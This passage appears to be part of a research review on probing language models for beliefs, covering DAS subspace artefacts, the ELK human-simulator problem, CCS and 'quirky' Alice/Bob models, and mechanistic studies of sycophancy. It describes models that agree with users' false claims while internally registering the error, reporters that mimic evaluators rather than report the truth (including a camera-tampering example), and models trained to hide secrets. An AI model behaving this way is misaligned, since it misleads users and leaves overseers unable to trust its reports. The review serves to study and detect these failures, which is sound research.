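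The companion paper uses the same three models that failed the visibility task. They are adequate there because the main experiments state both values in the text, so the model doesn't have to infer anything from what a character saw. The swap also doesn't require the model to choose correctly on its own, since it tests whether an intervention can change which value the model outputs. This is also a weakness, because the 3B model could not reliably distinguish a belief from a conflicting fact, even with worked examples. A successful swap in that model is therefore weaker evidence of how a model reaches correct answers than the results at 7B and 14B.

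Another companion experiment separates the colour a model reports from the colour it uses for inference. The text gives an object a colour and a rule that assigns objects to people by colour. A subspace trained to change the reported colour did so every time but did not change the conclusion drawn from the rule. A second subspace changed the conclusion but mostly did not change the reported colour. Controlling the reported colour therefore does not guarantee control over the colour the model uses for inference.

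### Could the search have created the mechanism?

DAS can select any subspace that produces the desired answer, even if the network doesn't normally use it for that purpose. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove an extreme case of this problem in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. Under fairly mild assumptions, one can match any network that solves a task to any algorithm for that task, provided the map between them can be arbitrarily complex. In their experiments, language models with random, untrained parameters appeared to implement an algorithm for completing sentences about who gave what to whom, with 100% success under intervention.

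Steele and colleagues reply that they allow only linear subspaces, which the theorem does not cover, and that they count only effects above those of random subspaces. They also cite results that the search was not set up to produce. The slot trained on belief also affected the answer about reality, stated and inferred beliefs largely shared a slot, and the two routers hardly affected each other's answers. Finally, they cite the removal experiment, which copies nothing from another text.

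The reply addresses the theorem but not everything in the paper by Sutter and colleagues. They also found that linear maps sometimes scored higher than the network, and so may also "learn the task". Something similar may have happened with the routers in Qwen2.5-7B, which worked in 100% of cases, although the unmodified model gave the believed colour only 82% of the time. If the 100% covers all the test items and not just those the model answered correctly, the swap separates belief from reality better than the model does. Sutter and colleagues also found that a learned map failed on names absent from its training set. The tests of the slot and the router are less demanding than a test on new names, because they recombine words from a few short lists.

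*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes a more specific way that a linear subspace can mislead. Suppose activations along a direction $a$ differ between questions about belief and questions about reality but don't affect the answer, while activations along another direction, $b$, could affect the answer but never vary in normal use. Swapping activations along the combination $v = (a+b)/\sqrt{2}$ then uses the difference in $a$ to push the activations along $b$, which opens a normally dormant pathway.

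The removal experiment does not fully exclude this. Suppose the activations have a value of $+1$ along $a$ for belief questions, $-1$ for reality questions, and always 0 along $b$. Copying the $v$ part of a reality question into a belief question changes the value along $b$ from 0 to $-1$. Removing $v$ from the belief question changes the value along $b$ in the same direction but half as far, to $-\tfrac{1}{2}$. A pathway that the network never normally uses could therefore produce both the successful swaps and the collapse towards the other colour.

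Copying the whole activation vector would be a better check, since it leaves $b$ at its normal value. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, recommend this comparison for every learned subspace. Across six small models and a range of grammatical and factual tasks, they found that copying a single DAS direction changed the output significantly more than copying the whole vector at 16,489 of 18,221 locations. In one film review, copying the whole vector at the verb moved the output 9% as far as replacing the entire review would, while copying only the DAS direction moved it 86% as far.

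Copying part of a vector can have a larger effect than copying all of it, because the remaining directions may move the answer the opposite way. The effects of the separate parts approximately add up to the effect of the whole, so a search for larger effects will favour a part that excludes the opposing directions. At 4,300 of the locations, copying the DAS direction had a significant positive effect and copying the whole vector did not, although most of those effects were small.

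Tanyel and Ayvaz did not study belief, and their results don't show that the router is an artefact. But Steele and colleagues compare their subspaces with random ones, not with the whole vector. They could test the whole vector within a single story by copying it from the end of "In fact the cup is" to the end of "Anna thinks the cup is". If this changed the answer to "red" at the layer where the router acts, the choice between belief and reality would be present in the network's own activations at that layer. If the answer changed only when they copied the eight learned directions, the search for those directions would be the more likely source of the effect.

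## Named speakers who are wrong: whose answer does a probe find?

The colour of Anna's cup appears only in the text, but a model can check the claims of some other mistaken speakers. If a prompt states that Alice thinks a scathing film review is positive, or that Bob thinks 23 + 41 = 74, the network may well also compute the right answer. A probe meant to read out the right answer could then read out the speaker's instead.

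### The human simulator

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes this problem for systems that understand more than the people checking them. In its example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault. A network predicts what a camera will show after each possible plan, and the AI carries out a plan whose predicted video looks good to people. Some videos may look good only because somebody has tampered with the camera. To predict such a video correctly, the network must account for the tampering, so it would help if people could find out from the network whether the diamond is still there.

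The obvious approach is to train a reporter, an added part of the network that answers questions using the predictor's internal computations. People can supply correct answers only for scenes they understand, and two different reporters would fit those answers equally well. One is a direct translator, which puts the predictor's information about the scene into human terms, and the other is a human simulator, which predicts what a person would believe after watching the video. Their answers differ only when the tampering is too clever for people to notice, and the training data contain no such scenes. If people make mistakes in the answers they supply, training favours the human simulator, which reproduces them.

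Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turn this argument into two theorems. First, if the evaluator makes mistakes in training that a system can learn to predict, any system that earns the highest possible score under all conditions must be simulating the evaluator. Second, if the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce the simulator, unless the method favours one top-scoring system over another. The second theorem rules out a guarantee of honesty but doesn't establish how likely failure is. It also covers only methods that judge a system by its behaviour. A method that reads activations might do better, if something in them distinguishes what the network has worked out from what it represents other people as believing.

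The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes one such idea, which is to penalise a reporter if its activations help another model predict what people will believe. This might also penalise an honest reporter, since people are often right.

### Authors with different beliefs

Language models learn from text written by people who contradict each other. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, argued that a model trained on such text learns to infer what kind of author is writing and to continue accordingly. He demonstrated this with an artificial encyclopedia. A third of its authors believe one set of statements (A), a third believe another set (B), and the rest believe both sets, even where they contradict each other. Each of the 10,000 documents lists ten statements by a single author, without naming the author's type.

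Andreas trained a small recurrent network, an older design that reads one token at a time, to predict these texts. A linear probe on the network's state at the fifth token identified the author's type in 98% of new documents. That is about the best possible score if each token is one statement and the two sets are separate and equal in size, because one in sixteen authors who believe everything will have drawn on only one set by then. When Andreas started the network from its average state for A documents, it wrote as an A author 89% of the time, so this information also affected the output.

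Nothing in the encyclopedia marks either set as true, so the network could learn only who believes what. Andreas similarly concludes that when a language model is trained on conflicting authors, beliefs belong to the individual authors the model represents, and we shouldn't expect the model as a whole to have any. But real authors agree about far more than the encyclopedia's authors do. Representing the widely shared answer would help a model predict many of them, and a probe might find that answer even when the current speaker is wrong.

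### Contrast-consistent search

Using human labels to train a probe creates the human simulator problem. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), Collin Burns and colleagues proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method that needs no labels. It looks for a direction in the activations that gives a statement and its negation probabilities that add up to one, as beliefs should.

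The method turns each question into two texts, $x_i^+$ ending in "Yes" and $x_i^-$ ending in "No", and collects the activations for both. It then normalises the two groups separately, which removes most of the trivial difference between a text ending in "Yes" and one ending in "No". Finally, it trains a linear probe $p$ to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CCS}} = \sum_i \Big(\big[p(x_i^+) - (1 - p(x_i^-))\big]^2 + \min\{p(x_i^+),\,p(x_i^-)\}^2\Big).$$

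The first term penalises probabilities that don't add up to one. The second stops the probe from satisfying the first by outputting 0.5 every time. The loss doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true", so researchers usually use a few labelled examples to decide.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, showed that many other features satisfy this loss equally well. Take a hostile film review followed by "Alice thinks it is positive." The two texts then end with "I think it is positive" and "I think it is negative". Four possible probes would score as follows:

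| What the probe responds to | $p$ for the "positive" ending | $p$ for the "negative" ending | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the ending fits the review | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Whether the ending agrees with Alice | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Nothing | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Alice's opinion, whatever the ending | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The probe that matches Alice's opinion does as well as the one that classifies the review correctly. The last row shows that a direction encoding only her opinion would not be enough, because it would give both texts the same value. The network also has to encode whether the ending matches her opinion.

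Farquhar and colleagues prove that for any yes-or-no property $h$ of a question $q_i$, a probe with $p(x_i^+) = h(q_i)$ and $p(x_i^-) = 1 - h(q_i)$ has zero loss. The property could be whether Alice approves or whether the question contains the letter "k". The proof doesn't show that a linear probe can express every such property, or that training will find it. In practice, what a probe finds depends on which features stand out most in the activations.

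### How far the probes followed Alice

Farquhar and colleagues tested this on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, and two versions of the 11-billion-parameter T5, one of them instruction-tuned. All three are now very old. For each test they trained 50 CCS probes that differed only in their random starting weights. They also applied two simpler methods, clustering and principal component analysis (PCA), to the differences within each pair of texts.

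When tested on Chinchilla with ordinary film reviews, all three methods usually identified the sentiment. When the researchers gave Alice a random opinion about each review, the probes predicted her opinion accurately but the sentiment poorly. When each text ended with a meaningless word, either "Banana" or "Shed", accuracy on sentiment fell to 50%, and many of the CCS probes sorted the texts perfectly by that word.

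The instruction-tuned T5 was less affected by Alice's opinion. Stating it once had too little effect, so the researchers had her repeat it in several ways.

These probes may not have found a representation of Alice's belief. Farquhar and colleagues point out that a probe could get the same results by detecting whether the word "positive" or "negative" occurs twice. The prompt also describes Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, which makes her answer the most likely way to complete "I think it is". A probe that tracked the likely next word would therefore seem to follow her too. Whichever explanation is right, the search did not find the sentiment it was supposed to find.

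The model probably still represented the reviews' sentiment. Logistic regression trained with correct labels did well in all the experiments, but Farquhar and colleagues tested it on its training texts, which a probe with thousands of weights can memorise. Their plots of the main directions of variation are better evidence, because they show the texts splitting mainly by Alice's opinion, with positive and negative reviews forming separate subgroups within each half.

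In another test, Alice sorts short texts by topic and, as an anti-capitalist, gives a wrong answer whenever the topic is a company. The prompt shows a few examples, then a new text without her opinion on it. In Chinchilla, almost half of the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answer for companies, while their accuracy on other topics stayed fairly high. PCA and clustering mostly gave the right topic. The other two models did not show the effect.

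This result seems to be evidence that the probes picked up what Alice would answer, since no word in the new text gives it away, but they may instead have picked up whether the whole final sentence is true. The two texts in each pair end with 'Alice says "Choice 1"' and 'Alice says "Choice 2"'. If Alice always gives the wrong answer about companies, the true sentence is the one in which she says the wrong choice. A probe that correctly classified the whole sentence would then count as having matched her answer. This problem does not arise in the same form in the film-review test, where the final sentence begins "I think".

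*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) later repeated the film-review test on Mistral-7B. With Alice's opinion present, CCS reached 56% accuracy on sentiment. Sorting the activations into clusters and normalising each cluster separately raised this to 77%, because it removed much of the difference that her opinion made. In the other models tested, her opinion often interfered with the probes, but less than Farquhar and colleagues had reported.

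The correction works only if the distracting feature produces recognisable clusters, and it doesn't make the loss more specific to knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues cite an analysis by Scott Emmons in which PCA, which ignores the consistency condition, is 97–98% as effective as CCS. Most of the original success therefore came from comparing paired texts.

### Models trained to be wrong for Bob

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) chose the mistakes a named speaker would make. They fine-tuned eight models, with between 410 million and 12 billion parameters, on each of twelve sets of two-choice questions, producing 96 "quirky" models. Each model learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make a particular kind of mistake when it contained Bob.

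Bob's mistakes follow rules. He accepts a sum if its first digit is one too high. He thinks a city is in the Northern Hemisphere if its longitude is above zero, and that a product review is positive if it contains any word from a list of 2,000 positive words. Unlike Alice in the film-review prompts, he doesn't state his opinion in the text, so the model has to infer his answer.

In a small version of the problem with the reporter, Mallen and colleagues trained linear probes on Alice's prompts and then applied them to Bob's. The right answer is also the model's answer in Alice's prompts, so a probe could learn to read either, but the two often differ in Bob's.

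They scored each probe by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen true example above a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. They then calculated how much of the gap between Bob's answers and Alice's the probe had closed:

$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{AUROC} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{floor}}}{\text{AUROC}_{\text{ceiling}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{floor}}}$$

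A probe trained to give Bob's answers in his prompts sets the floor of the score, and a probe trained to give the correct answers in Alice's prompts sets the ceiling. A probe that kept giving correct answers as reliably in Bob's prompts as in Alice's would score 100%.

They ran the test once with questions of all kinds and once with a harder split, training on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and testing on the hardest quarter of Bob's:

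| Probing method | All questions | Easy to hard |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 81% | 68% |
| Difference between the averages for true and false | 76% | 69% |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 73% | 60% |
| Logistic regression on paired texts | 89% | 75% |
| Difference between averages on paired texts | 85% | 72% |
| CCS | 66% | 54% |
| PCA on differences within pairs | 66% | 54% |

In the harder test, the best method had an AUROC of 0.79, between a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87. The method recovered 92% of the gap between floor and ceiling on product reviews but only 40% on science questions. For capital cities and book authors, the floor and ceiling were too close for the percentages to mean much.

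The layer mattered too. Probes on the middle layers usually gave the right answer in Bob's prompts, but some on later layers instead gave the answer the model was about to output. Mallen and colleagues therefore chose the earliest layer at which a probe's advantage over guessing reached 95% of its maximum. This rule uses only examples like those the probe was trained on, so researchers can apply it without knowing when the model is wrong.

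### Is it the truth or Alice's answer?

The results show that a model can give Bob's answer while its activations still contain the correct one. This is almost unavoidable for the arithmetic questions, because checking whether a sum is wrong in Bob's particular way requires computing the right sum. The other subjects are more informative because the model can produce Bob's answer without the correct one. His rule for hemispheres ignores latitude, and his rule for reviews only requires spotting words. The best probe still recovered 92% of the gap on both, so the model had apparently computed the correct answer anyway.

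Alice is always right, however, so the test can't distinguish a representation of the truth from a representation of Alice's answers. Mallen and colleagues also trained probes on Bob's prompts to predict Bob's answers, and these did not simply switch to the model's output when applied to Alice's prompts, so information about Bob's answers seems to be available there too. If so, the network encodes more than one speaker's answer at a time, and the labels used to train a probe determine which answer it finds. A third speaker who was right about some subjects and wrong about others would help to distinguish the truth from Alice's answers.

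Fine-tuning may also have made the two speakers unusually easy to separate. The models had learned the facts before they saw Bob's rules, and fine-tuning adjusted the models only slightly. When Mallen and colleagues retrained the whole network instead, the best method's recovery on the harder test fell from 76% to 69%, averaged over all the models except the largest. They also doubt that a network constantly represents what every person it has read about would say. The results could therefore differ for speakers known from ordinary training text, such as historical figures.

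### What the labels contribute

Both experiments used CCS, but it did much better in the quirky models, probably in part because Bob's opinion is not in the text, so a probe can't find it by matching words. When CCS probes failed in these models, they were mostly inaccurate on both Alice's and Bob's prompts, and they rarely failed by giving Bob's answer.

Another reason is the choice of training examples. The 54% in the table is for CCS trained only on Alice's easy questions. When Mallen and colleagues trained it on all the questions from both speakers, as it was meant to be used, recovery fell to 15%, even though they used Alice's answers to decide which end of the direction meant "true". Restricting the search to a trustworthy speaker's prompts therefore helped a lot. Adding her answers as labels helped further, since logistic regression on the same kind of paired texts recovered 75%.

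Labels also made the probes less sensitive to wording. In Mistral-7B, when the questions came in a mixture of styles instead of one fixed format, CCS dropped from 67% to −1%, while logistic regression on paired texts dropped only from 87% to 83%.

### Follow-ups in 2025 and 2026

Mallen and colleagues also tried to detect when a model was answering as Bob, without using any examples of his prompts. They recorded the outputs of the probes at every layer for Alice's easy questions, then flagged prompts that produced an unusual pattern of outputs. This distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of up to 0.95 on average. The detector did worse on subjects where the two speakers' answers hardly differed, which suggests that it was picking up how the model was answering and not just the name "Bob". Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tried many more detectors in *Mechanistic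 Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*. Some worked well on particular tasks, but none was effective for all models and tasks.

*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) studied models trained to keep secrets, such as a word in a guessing game or the user's gender, rather than mistaken speakers. Techniques that examine activations and techniques that use only the model's answers both helped auditors uncover the secrets. Researchers know each secret in advance, so they can check whether a technique finds it, but one specific secret may be easier to find than a general representation of truth.

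The closest successor to the Alice test is Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. They gave Llama 3.1 8B school maths problems, each with a correct and an incorrect solution, and added a character who agreed with one of the two at random. This lowered the accuracy of most methods, which included prompting as well as probes, by more than ten percentage points. Arbitrary changes to the text lowered accuracy much less, mostly by under five points for extra punctuation and under two for a change of tense.

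One of their probes was trained on labelled examples, which were simple comparisons of which number is larger. On statements by politicians and other public figures, this probe and nearly all the other methods tracked political leaning more closely than accuracy, even when the prompt asked about accuracy. Mallen and colleagues took their easy and hard questions from the same subject, which may be why labelled examples helped them more.

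Labels from an unrelated task were sometimes useful. On a test of spotting malicious computer commands, the probe trained on number comparisons reached an AUROC of 0.87 with Llama 3.1 70B. No other method exceeded 0.75 when its training examples were all or nearly all safe. With Llama 3.1 8B, the same probe reached only 0.67.

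## The user's stated belief and the model's own answer

The user may be wrong too, not just characters in a prompt like Alice and Bob. Suppose a user writes, "I believe Sydney is the capital of Australia." The model may agree, correct the user, or just report the belief when asked. To handle all of these cases, it needs separate answers for what the user believes (Sydney) and what is true (Canberra).

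When a user asks for the capital, a model may give the user's answer instead of its own, which researchers call sycophancy. It may also give its own answer when the user asks what they themselves believe. In either case, the network may still contain the other answer. Mallen and colleagues found that a probe could recover the correct answer from their quirky models even when the models gave Bob's.

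### Reporting a false belief

In *Belief in the Machine*, Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024) gave models prompts of the form "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" The right answer is yes, whether or not X is true. When X was false, the 15 models they tested were right 54.4% of the time about the user's belief and 80.7% of the time about a third person's, such as Mary's.

The journal version covers 24 models and 1,000 statements, half of them false. The publisher's summary, Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), compares how often models acknowledged false and true beliefs:

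| Whose belief | Drop for false beliefs, models before GPT-4o | Drop for false beliefs, GPT-4o and later |
|---|---|---|
| The user's ("I believe") | 38.6% | 34.3% |
| A third person's ("Mary believes") | 15.5% | 1.6% |

The newer models rarely made this error about Mary, but they still made it about the user. Dolan (2025), in *Scientists just uncovered a major limitation in how AI models understand truth*, reports that they correctly acknowledged 95% of third-person false beliefs and 62.6% of first-person ones. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.2% on the user's true beliefs to 64.4% on false ones, and DeepSeek R1's fell from over 90% to 14.4%. These models could evidently attribute false beliefs to other people, so something about the user's question caused their errors.

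People rarely ask whether they believe what they have just said, so a model may take the question as a request to check the claim. Nguyen and Salim tested this explanation on ten open-weight models, including Qwen 3.5 and Gemma 3, in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase* (2026). They replaced "believe" with 17 other expressions and added instructions that required, permitted or forbade fact-checking. For false claims introduced by "believe", "think", "suppose" or "am certain", the models' accuracy was 48.3% without an extra instruction, 37.2% when they were told to check facts and 80.7% when they were told not to.

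The right answer is always yes, so an instruction could raise the score just by making models answer yes more often. The results for "I seriously doubt that X" are better evidence that fact-checking causes the errors. With that wording, models did worse when X was true (54.4%) than when it was false (69.1%). A model that checks the claim, finds it true and answers no would make this error. Forbidding fact-checking raised the two scores to 78.1% and 80.6%.

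Nguyen and Salim also reduced attention from the answer to the claim. In Llama 3.1 8B, this raised accuracy on the user's false beliefs from 59% to 71%, while accuracy at recognising the same claims as false fell only from 83% to 80%, so the model was not just saying yes to everything. The other nine models showed smaller, mixed or no effects, and Nguyen and Salim did not test the strongest commercial models.

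### Where the answer turns towards the user's

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, looked for where in the network a user's mistake changes the model's answer. They gave seven models multiple-choice questions from MMLU, first alone and then with a sentence such as "I believe the right answer is B", which always named a wrong option. The models chose the user's option 63.7% of the time on average, with a range from 46.6% to 95.1%.

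That rate includes errors the models would have made anyway. A model that guesses among four options picks the user's answer a quarter of the time, and the seven models included old base models such as Pythia and OPT. *THESIS-MoE* (2026) avoids this by counting agreement as sycophantic only if the model's answer changes when the user's belief is added.

To follow the answer through the layers, Wang and colleagues used the logit lens, which treats every layer as if it were the last. It takes the activations $h_\ell$ at the answer position after layer $\ell$ and applies the network's own final steps to them:

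$$p_\ell = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W\,\mathrm{Norm}(h_\ell)\big)$$

Here $W$ is the matrix that normally turns the last layer's output into a score for every possible token. The lens needs no training, unlike a probe. Wang and colleagues took the scores $l_A$ to $l_D$ for the four answer letters and rescaled them, so that the least favoured letter gets 0 and the most favoured gets 1:

$$DS(x) = \frac{l_x - \min(l_A,\dots,l_D)}{\max(l_A,\dots,l_D) - \min(l_A,\dots,l_D) + \epsilon}$$

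The tiny constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero.

In the first ten layers of Llama 3.1 8B, neither the right answer nor the user's answer stood out, whether or not the prompt included the user's opinion. Between layers 16 and 19, the model began to favor the right answer if the prompt left out the opinion, and the user's answer if the prompt included it. With the opinion included, the right answer never gained a clear lead. Wang and colleagues conclude that the opinion stops the model's factual preference from forming.

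However, the lens can only detect an answer that is already in the output format. If a middle layer encodes "Canberra" along directions that later layers have not yet translated into a letter, the lens will not detect it. The rescaling also hides how strong a preference is, because the favourite scores close to 1 even if it is only slightly ahead. So the curves are decent evidence of when the model starts to favour the user's letter, but weak evidence that it never worked out the right answer.

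Wang and colleagues then copied activations from one run into the other, an interchange intervention they call activation patching. Copying them from the plain question into the run with the opinion reduced Llama's agreement by 36%. Copying them the other way raised agreement to 47% on questions where the user had given no opinion.

They made the swap at the layer where the lens's predictions for the two runs differed most. One passage in the paper places this layer near 23, but the swap was at layer 32, and Llama 3.1 8B has only 32 layers. Activations copied at that point go almost straight into the answer, so the swap would have worked whatever the earlier layers had done. A swap at layer 19, where the preference seems to turn, would reveal much more about the cause.

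### "I believe" and "they believe"

The same researchers changed "I am a professor and I believe" to "A professor … and they believe". All seven models agreed more often when the wording was first-person, by 13.6 percentage points on average. The lens showed similar activity for both wordings until about layer 24, after which the first-person version differed more from the plain question. The lens compares predicted outputs, so a wording that changes more answers will tend to score higher on it, and the result doesn't explain why "I" has more influence.

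As in the belief reports, models keep their own answer more separate from a third person's belief than from a user's. But here the user's belief replaces the model's answer, whereas in the belief reports the model's answer replaces the user's belief, so the two errors may have different causes.

Distance from the user doesn't always weaken a claim. Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, compared "According to the verified source, the answer is X" with a user's "I'm a domain expert and I'm pretty sure the answer is X", where X was the same wrong answer. The source had more influence in most of the eight models. Kumar and Chopra then computed one direction from the effect of each sentence and removed it from the activations. These are the changes in agreement with the wrong answer in Qwen3.5-27B:

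| Direction removed | When the source endorsed the answer | When the user did |
|---|---|---|
| Source | −69.6 points | −16.8 points |
| User | −10.8 points | −41.6 points |

In GPT-OSS-20B and OLMo-3.1-32B, removing the matching direction also had a larger effect than removing other directions. In OLMo-2, removing a direction for the model's assistant persona reduced agreement with the source about as much as removing the matching direction, so the result there is unclear.

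The network therefore carries some information about who endorsed the answer, and that information affects its output, but this falls short of representing what the user believes. The two sentences also differ in how certain they sound, and both directions come from prompts where somebody endorses a wrong answer. The directions could encode that a user is pressing the model without encoding which answer the user has in mind.

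Findings differ on whether expertise matters. Wang and colleagues varied whether the user claimed to be a beginner or an expert, and agreement changed by at most 4.4% in any model. But *Who Endorsed It?* (2026) found that wrong endorsements had more influence the more expert the endorser was. Models may treat users' claims about themselves differently from descriptions of other people, which could explain the difference.

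Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, measured how far each kind of claim moves an answer. They took the model's lead for its own answer $\hat a$ over the suggested one $x$, and subtracted the lead that remained after the suggestion $s$:

$$\text{push} = \log\frac{p_0(\hat a)}{p_0(x)} - \log\frac{p(\hat a\mid s)}{p(x\mid s)}$$

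The user's suggestion can change the model's answer only if its influence is at least as large as the model's initial preference for its own answer over the suggested one. A model may therefore keep its answer because the user had little influence or because it was very sure to begin with, and counting changed answers does not show which.

Across 13 checkpoints of 7- and 8-billion-parameter models, even a sentence that endorsed nothing ("One of the listed options is B") moved models toward the named option at least half as much as a professor's endorsement did. So part of what looks like deference in such tests is a response to the mention of the letter. Base models already ranked the sources in much the same order as their fine-tuned versions, agreeing on 196 of 200 comparisons.

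When the user instead objected to a correct answer with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the base models mostly kept the answer, while every fine-tuned model dropped it more often than its base did. It seems that base models already tend to use whatever the prompt suggests, and that fine-tuning adds a tendency to give in to disagreement.

### Does the network still register the mistake?

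In *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, Pandey (2026) argues that sycophantic models notice the user's error and agree anyway, rather than failing to notice it. Pandey ranked the attention heads in twelve open-weight models by how much their output differed between prompts where the user was wrong and prompts where the user was right. Pandey also ranked them using true and false statements with no user involved. Between 40% and 87% of the top heads were the same in both rankings. In Gemma-2-2B, 13 of the top 15 heads were the same, where chance would give about one.

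Switching off the shared heads in that model raised sycophancy from 28% to 81% but barely changed its accuracy on facts, which went from 69% to 70%. Probes trained on the user prompts also separated true from false statements presented without a user, with an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.85 in three models but only 0.61 in the smallest, Qwen2.5-1.5B. Meta's later training of Llama 70B cut sycophancy from 39% to 3.5% between versions 3.1 and 3.3, while most of the shared heads stayed the same.

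This is good evidence that networks mark a user's false claim as false in a similar way to other false claims. It is weaker evidence that they do so when they agree with the user. The head rankings average over all prompts, regardless of the model's answer, and Gemma disagreed with the user in most cases before the heads were switched off. The average could be similar even if the signal was strong when Gemma disagreed and absent when it agreed.

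The experiment also cannot identify a representation of the user's belief, because the user endorses the claim in every prompt and only the claim's truth varies. For contested opinions, Pandey found that many of the same heads were involved, but the direction was nearly at right angles to the one for factual errors. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) found a more unified representation of the two in Gemma-3-12B and more distinct ones in Llama-3.1-8B.

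*A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy* (2026) seems to contradict Pandey. Probes were trained on plain questions to read the letter of the correct answer from Gemma-2-9B's activations. When the prompt added that a board-certified physician endorsed a wrong answer, the probes' accuracy fell below chance. It fell less when the endorser had less authority. The paper concludes that the endorsement actively erases the correct answer.

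The probes may have been detecting the model's upcoming output, which on plain questions, as in Alice's prompts, is usually also the right answer. If so, the same probes will give the physician's letter once the physician's endorsement has changed the output. A nonlinear probe trained on the same plain questions would have the same problem. To show that the model no longer represents the right answer, researchers would have to train a new probe on prompts that include the endorsement and find that it fails too. In that case, both papers could be right, since a network might represent that the suggested answer is wrong without still representing the right one.

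Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, found a related problem in Qwen2.5-7B. A probe trained to recognise correct first answers gave higher readings after the user's reply both when the model switched to the right answer and when it stuck to a wrong one. The probe tracked the answer the model settled on, whether or not that answer was true. On four of the other models Tran tested, the pattern did not hold for new questions.

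### Who the user is and what the user believes

Researchers had already read other information about users from a network's activations. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes to recognise a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status in Llama 2 13B-chat. Language models wrote the training conversations by playing users of each type. The researchers added an unfinished reply to the conversation, such as "I think the age of this user is", and applied the probe at its last token. The probes were 94% to 98% accurate on held-out conversations.

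The unfinished reply might have prompted the model to work out something it had not yet represented. A second set of probes read the end of the user's message, without the unfinished reply, and still reached 91% to 96% accuracy. These probes also steered the model better than the first set. Chen and colleagues added the probes' directions at layers 20 to 29 while the model answered 30 questions per attribute, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. GPT-4 then correctly matched pairs of replies to the kinds of user they were meant for in 93% to 100% of cases.

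Some of the changes affected the facts in the model's answers. When asked about travel to Hawaii, the model at first offered both direct and connecting flights. When the user's status was set to low, its answer was that there were no direct flights. A model's inferences about the user can therefore change what it presents as true, even if the user has expressed no view on it.

An attribute such as age is much simpler than a belief, because it takes one of a few values and applies to the whole conversation. A belief connects the user to a particular claim, and the same user has different beliefs about Sydney, vaccines and a film. Two graduates of the same age may disagree about Australia's capital, so none of these four probes could identify which of them said Sydney. At best, a probe that detects a child could help predict the mistakes that children commonly make. To rule out this kind of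 indirect prediction, a test of belief probes should change only the claim the user accepts and keep every other clue about the user the same.

The education probe casts doubt on one conclusion by Wang and colleagues, who attributed the small effect of expertise to models not encoding it. They found that average activations for beginners, intermediates and experts pointed in similar directions (cosines of 0.90 to 0.997), while those for prompts with no stated expertise pointed the opposite way (−0.955 to −0.998). Centring the data would produce this pattern by itself, because if four groups of equal size average to zero and three lie close together, the fourth must lie on the opposite side. A probe trained to distinguish beginners from experts would be a fairer test. The model may well represent expertise without using it to choose an answer.

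### An experiment with both labels

No known 2026 study trains one probe for what the user believes and another for the model's own answer, then applies both to the same activations. Several studies include parts of this design. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) describes a dataset that first records the model's own answer and then adds a user who prefers either that answer or a different one. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), the model agrees with a user who is right in 29% of the non-sycophantic examples, so a probe that detects only agreement misclassifies them. *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) used activations in reasoning models to predict how far the model leaned towards the right answer or the user's wrong one. Because this puts both answers on a single scale, a lean towards the user's answer could mean that the model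 represents the user's view more strongly or the facts more weakly.

The missing experiment would give each statement two labels, much as Zhu and colleagues did for Noor and the milk. If the model answers "Canberra" when asked without any opinion in the prompt, the four combinations are:

| The user believes it is | Statement | True according to the user | True according to the model's own answer |
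|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | The capital is Canberra | Yes | Yes |
| Sydney | The capital is Sydney | Yes | No |
| Sydney | The capital is Canberra | No | Yes |
| Canberra | The capital is Sydney | No | No |

The questions should include some that the model gets wrong on its own, because otherwise its answer would always match the truth. The user should also mention both cities, for example "I used to think it was Canberra, but it's Sydney". If the user named only one, a probe could find the user's belief by checking whether the statement repeats that name.

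Asking the model what the user believes would help with the problem in the physician experiment, because the model can then correctly answer "Sydney" without agreeing with the user. If the probe for the model's own answer switches to Sydney, it has probably been detecting the model's next word all along. If it stays on Canberra, researchers could apply it to cases where the model agrees with the user and check whether it still indicates Canberra.

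Interchange interventions could then test whether the network uses the two answers separately. Replacing Sydney with Melbourne in the activations that represent the user's answer should change the model's response to "What do I think the capital is?" but not to "What is the capital?", provided the model doesn't defer to the user. This could be more complicated than the test with Anna's cup, because both of the cup's colours were in the text, whereas a user who is wrong about Australia may never mention Canberra. The network may retrieve Canberra from what it learned in training only when a question requires it, so the probes would have to read the activations after the question as well as before it.

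## Factuality readings that change during a conversation

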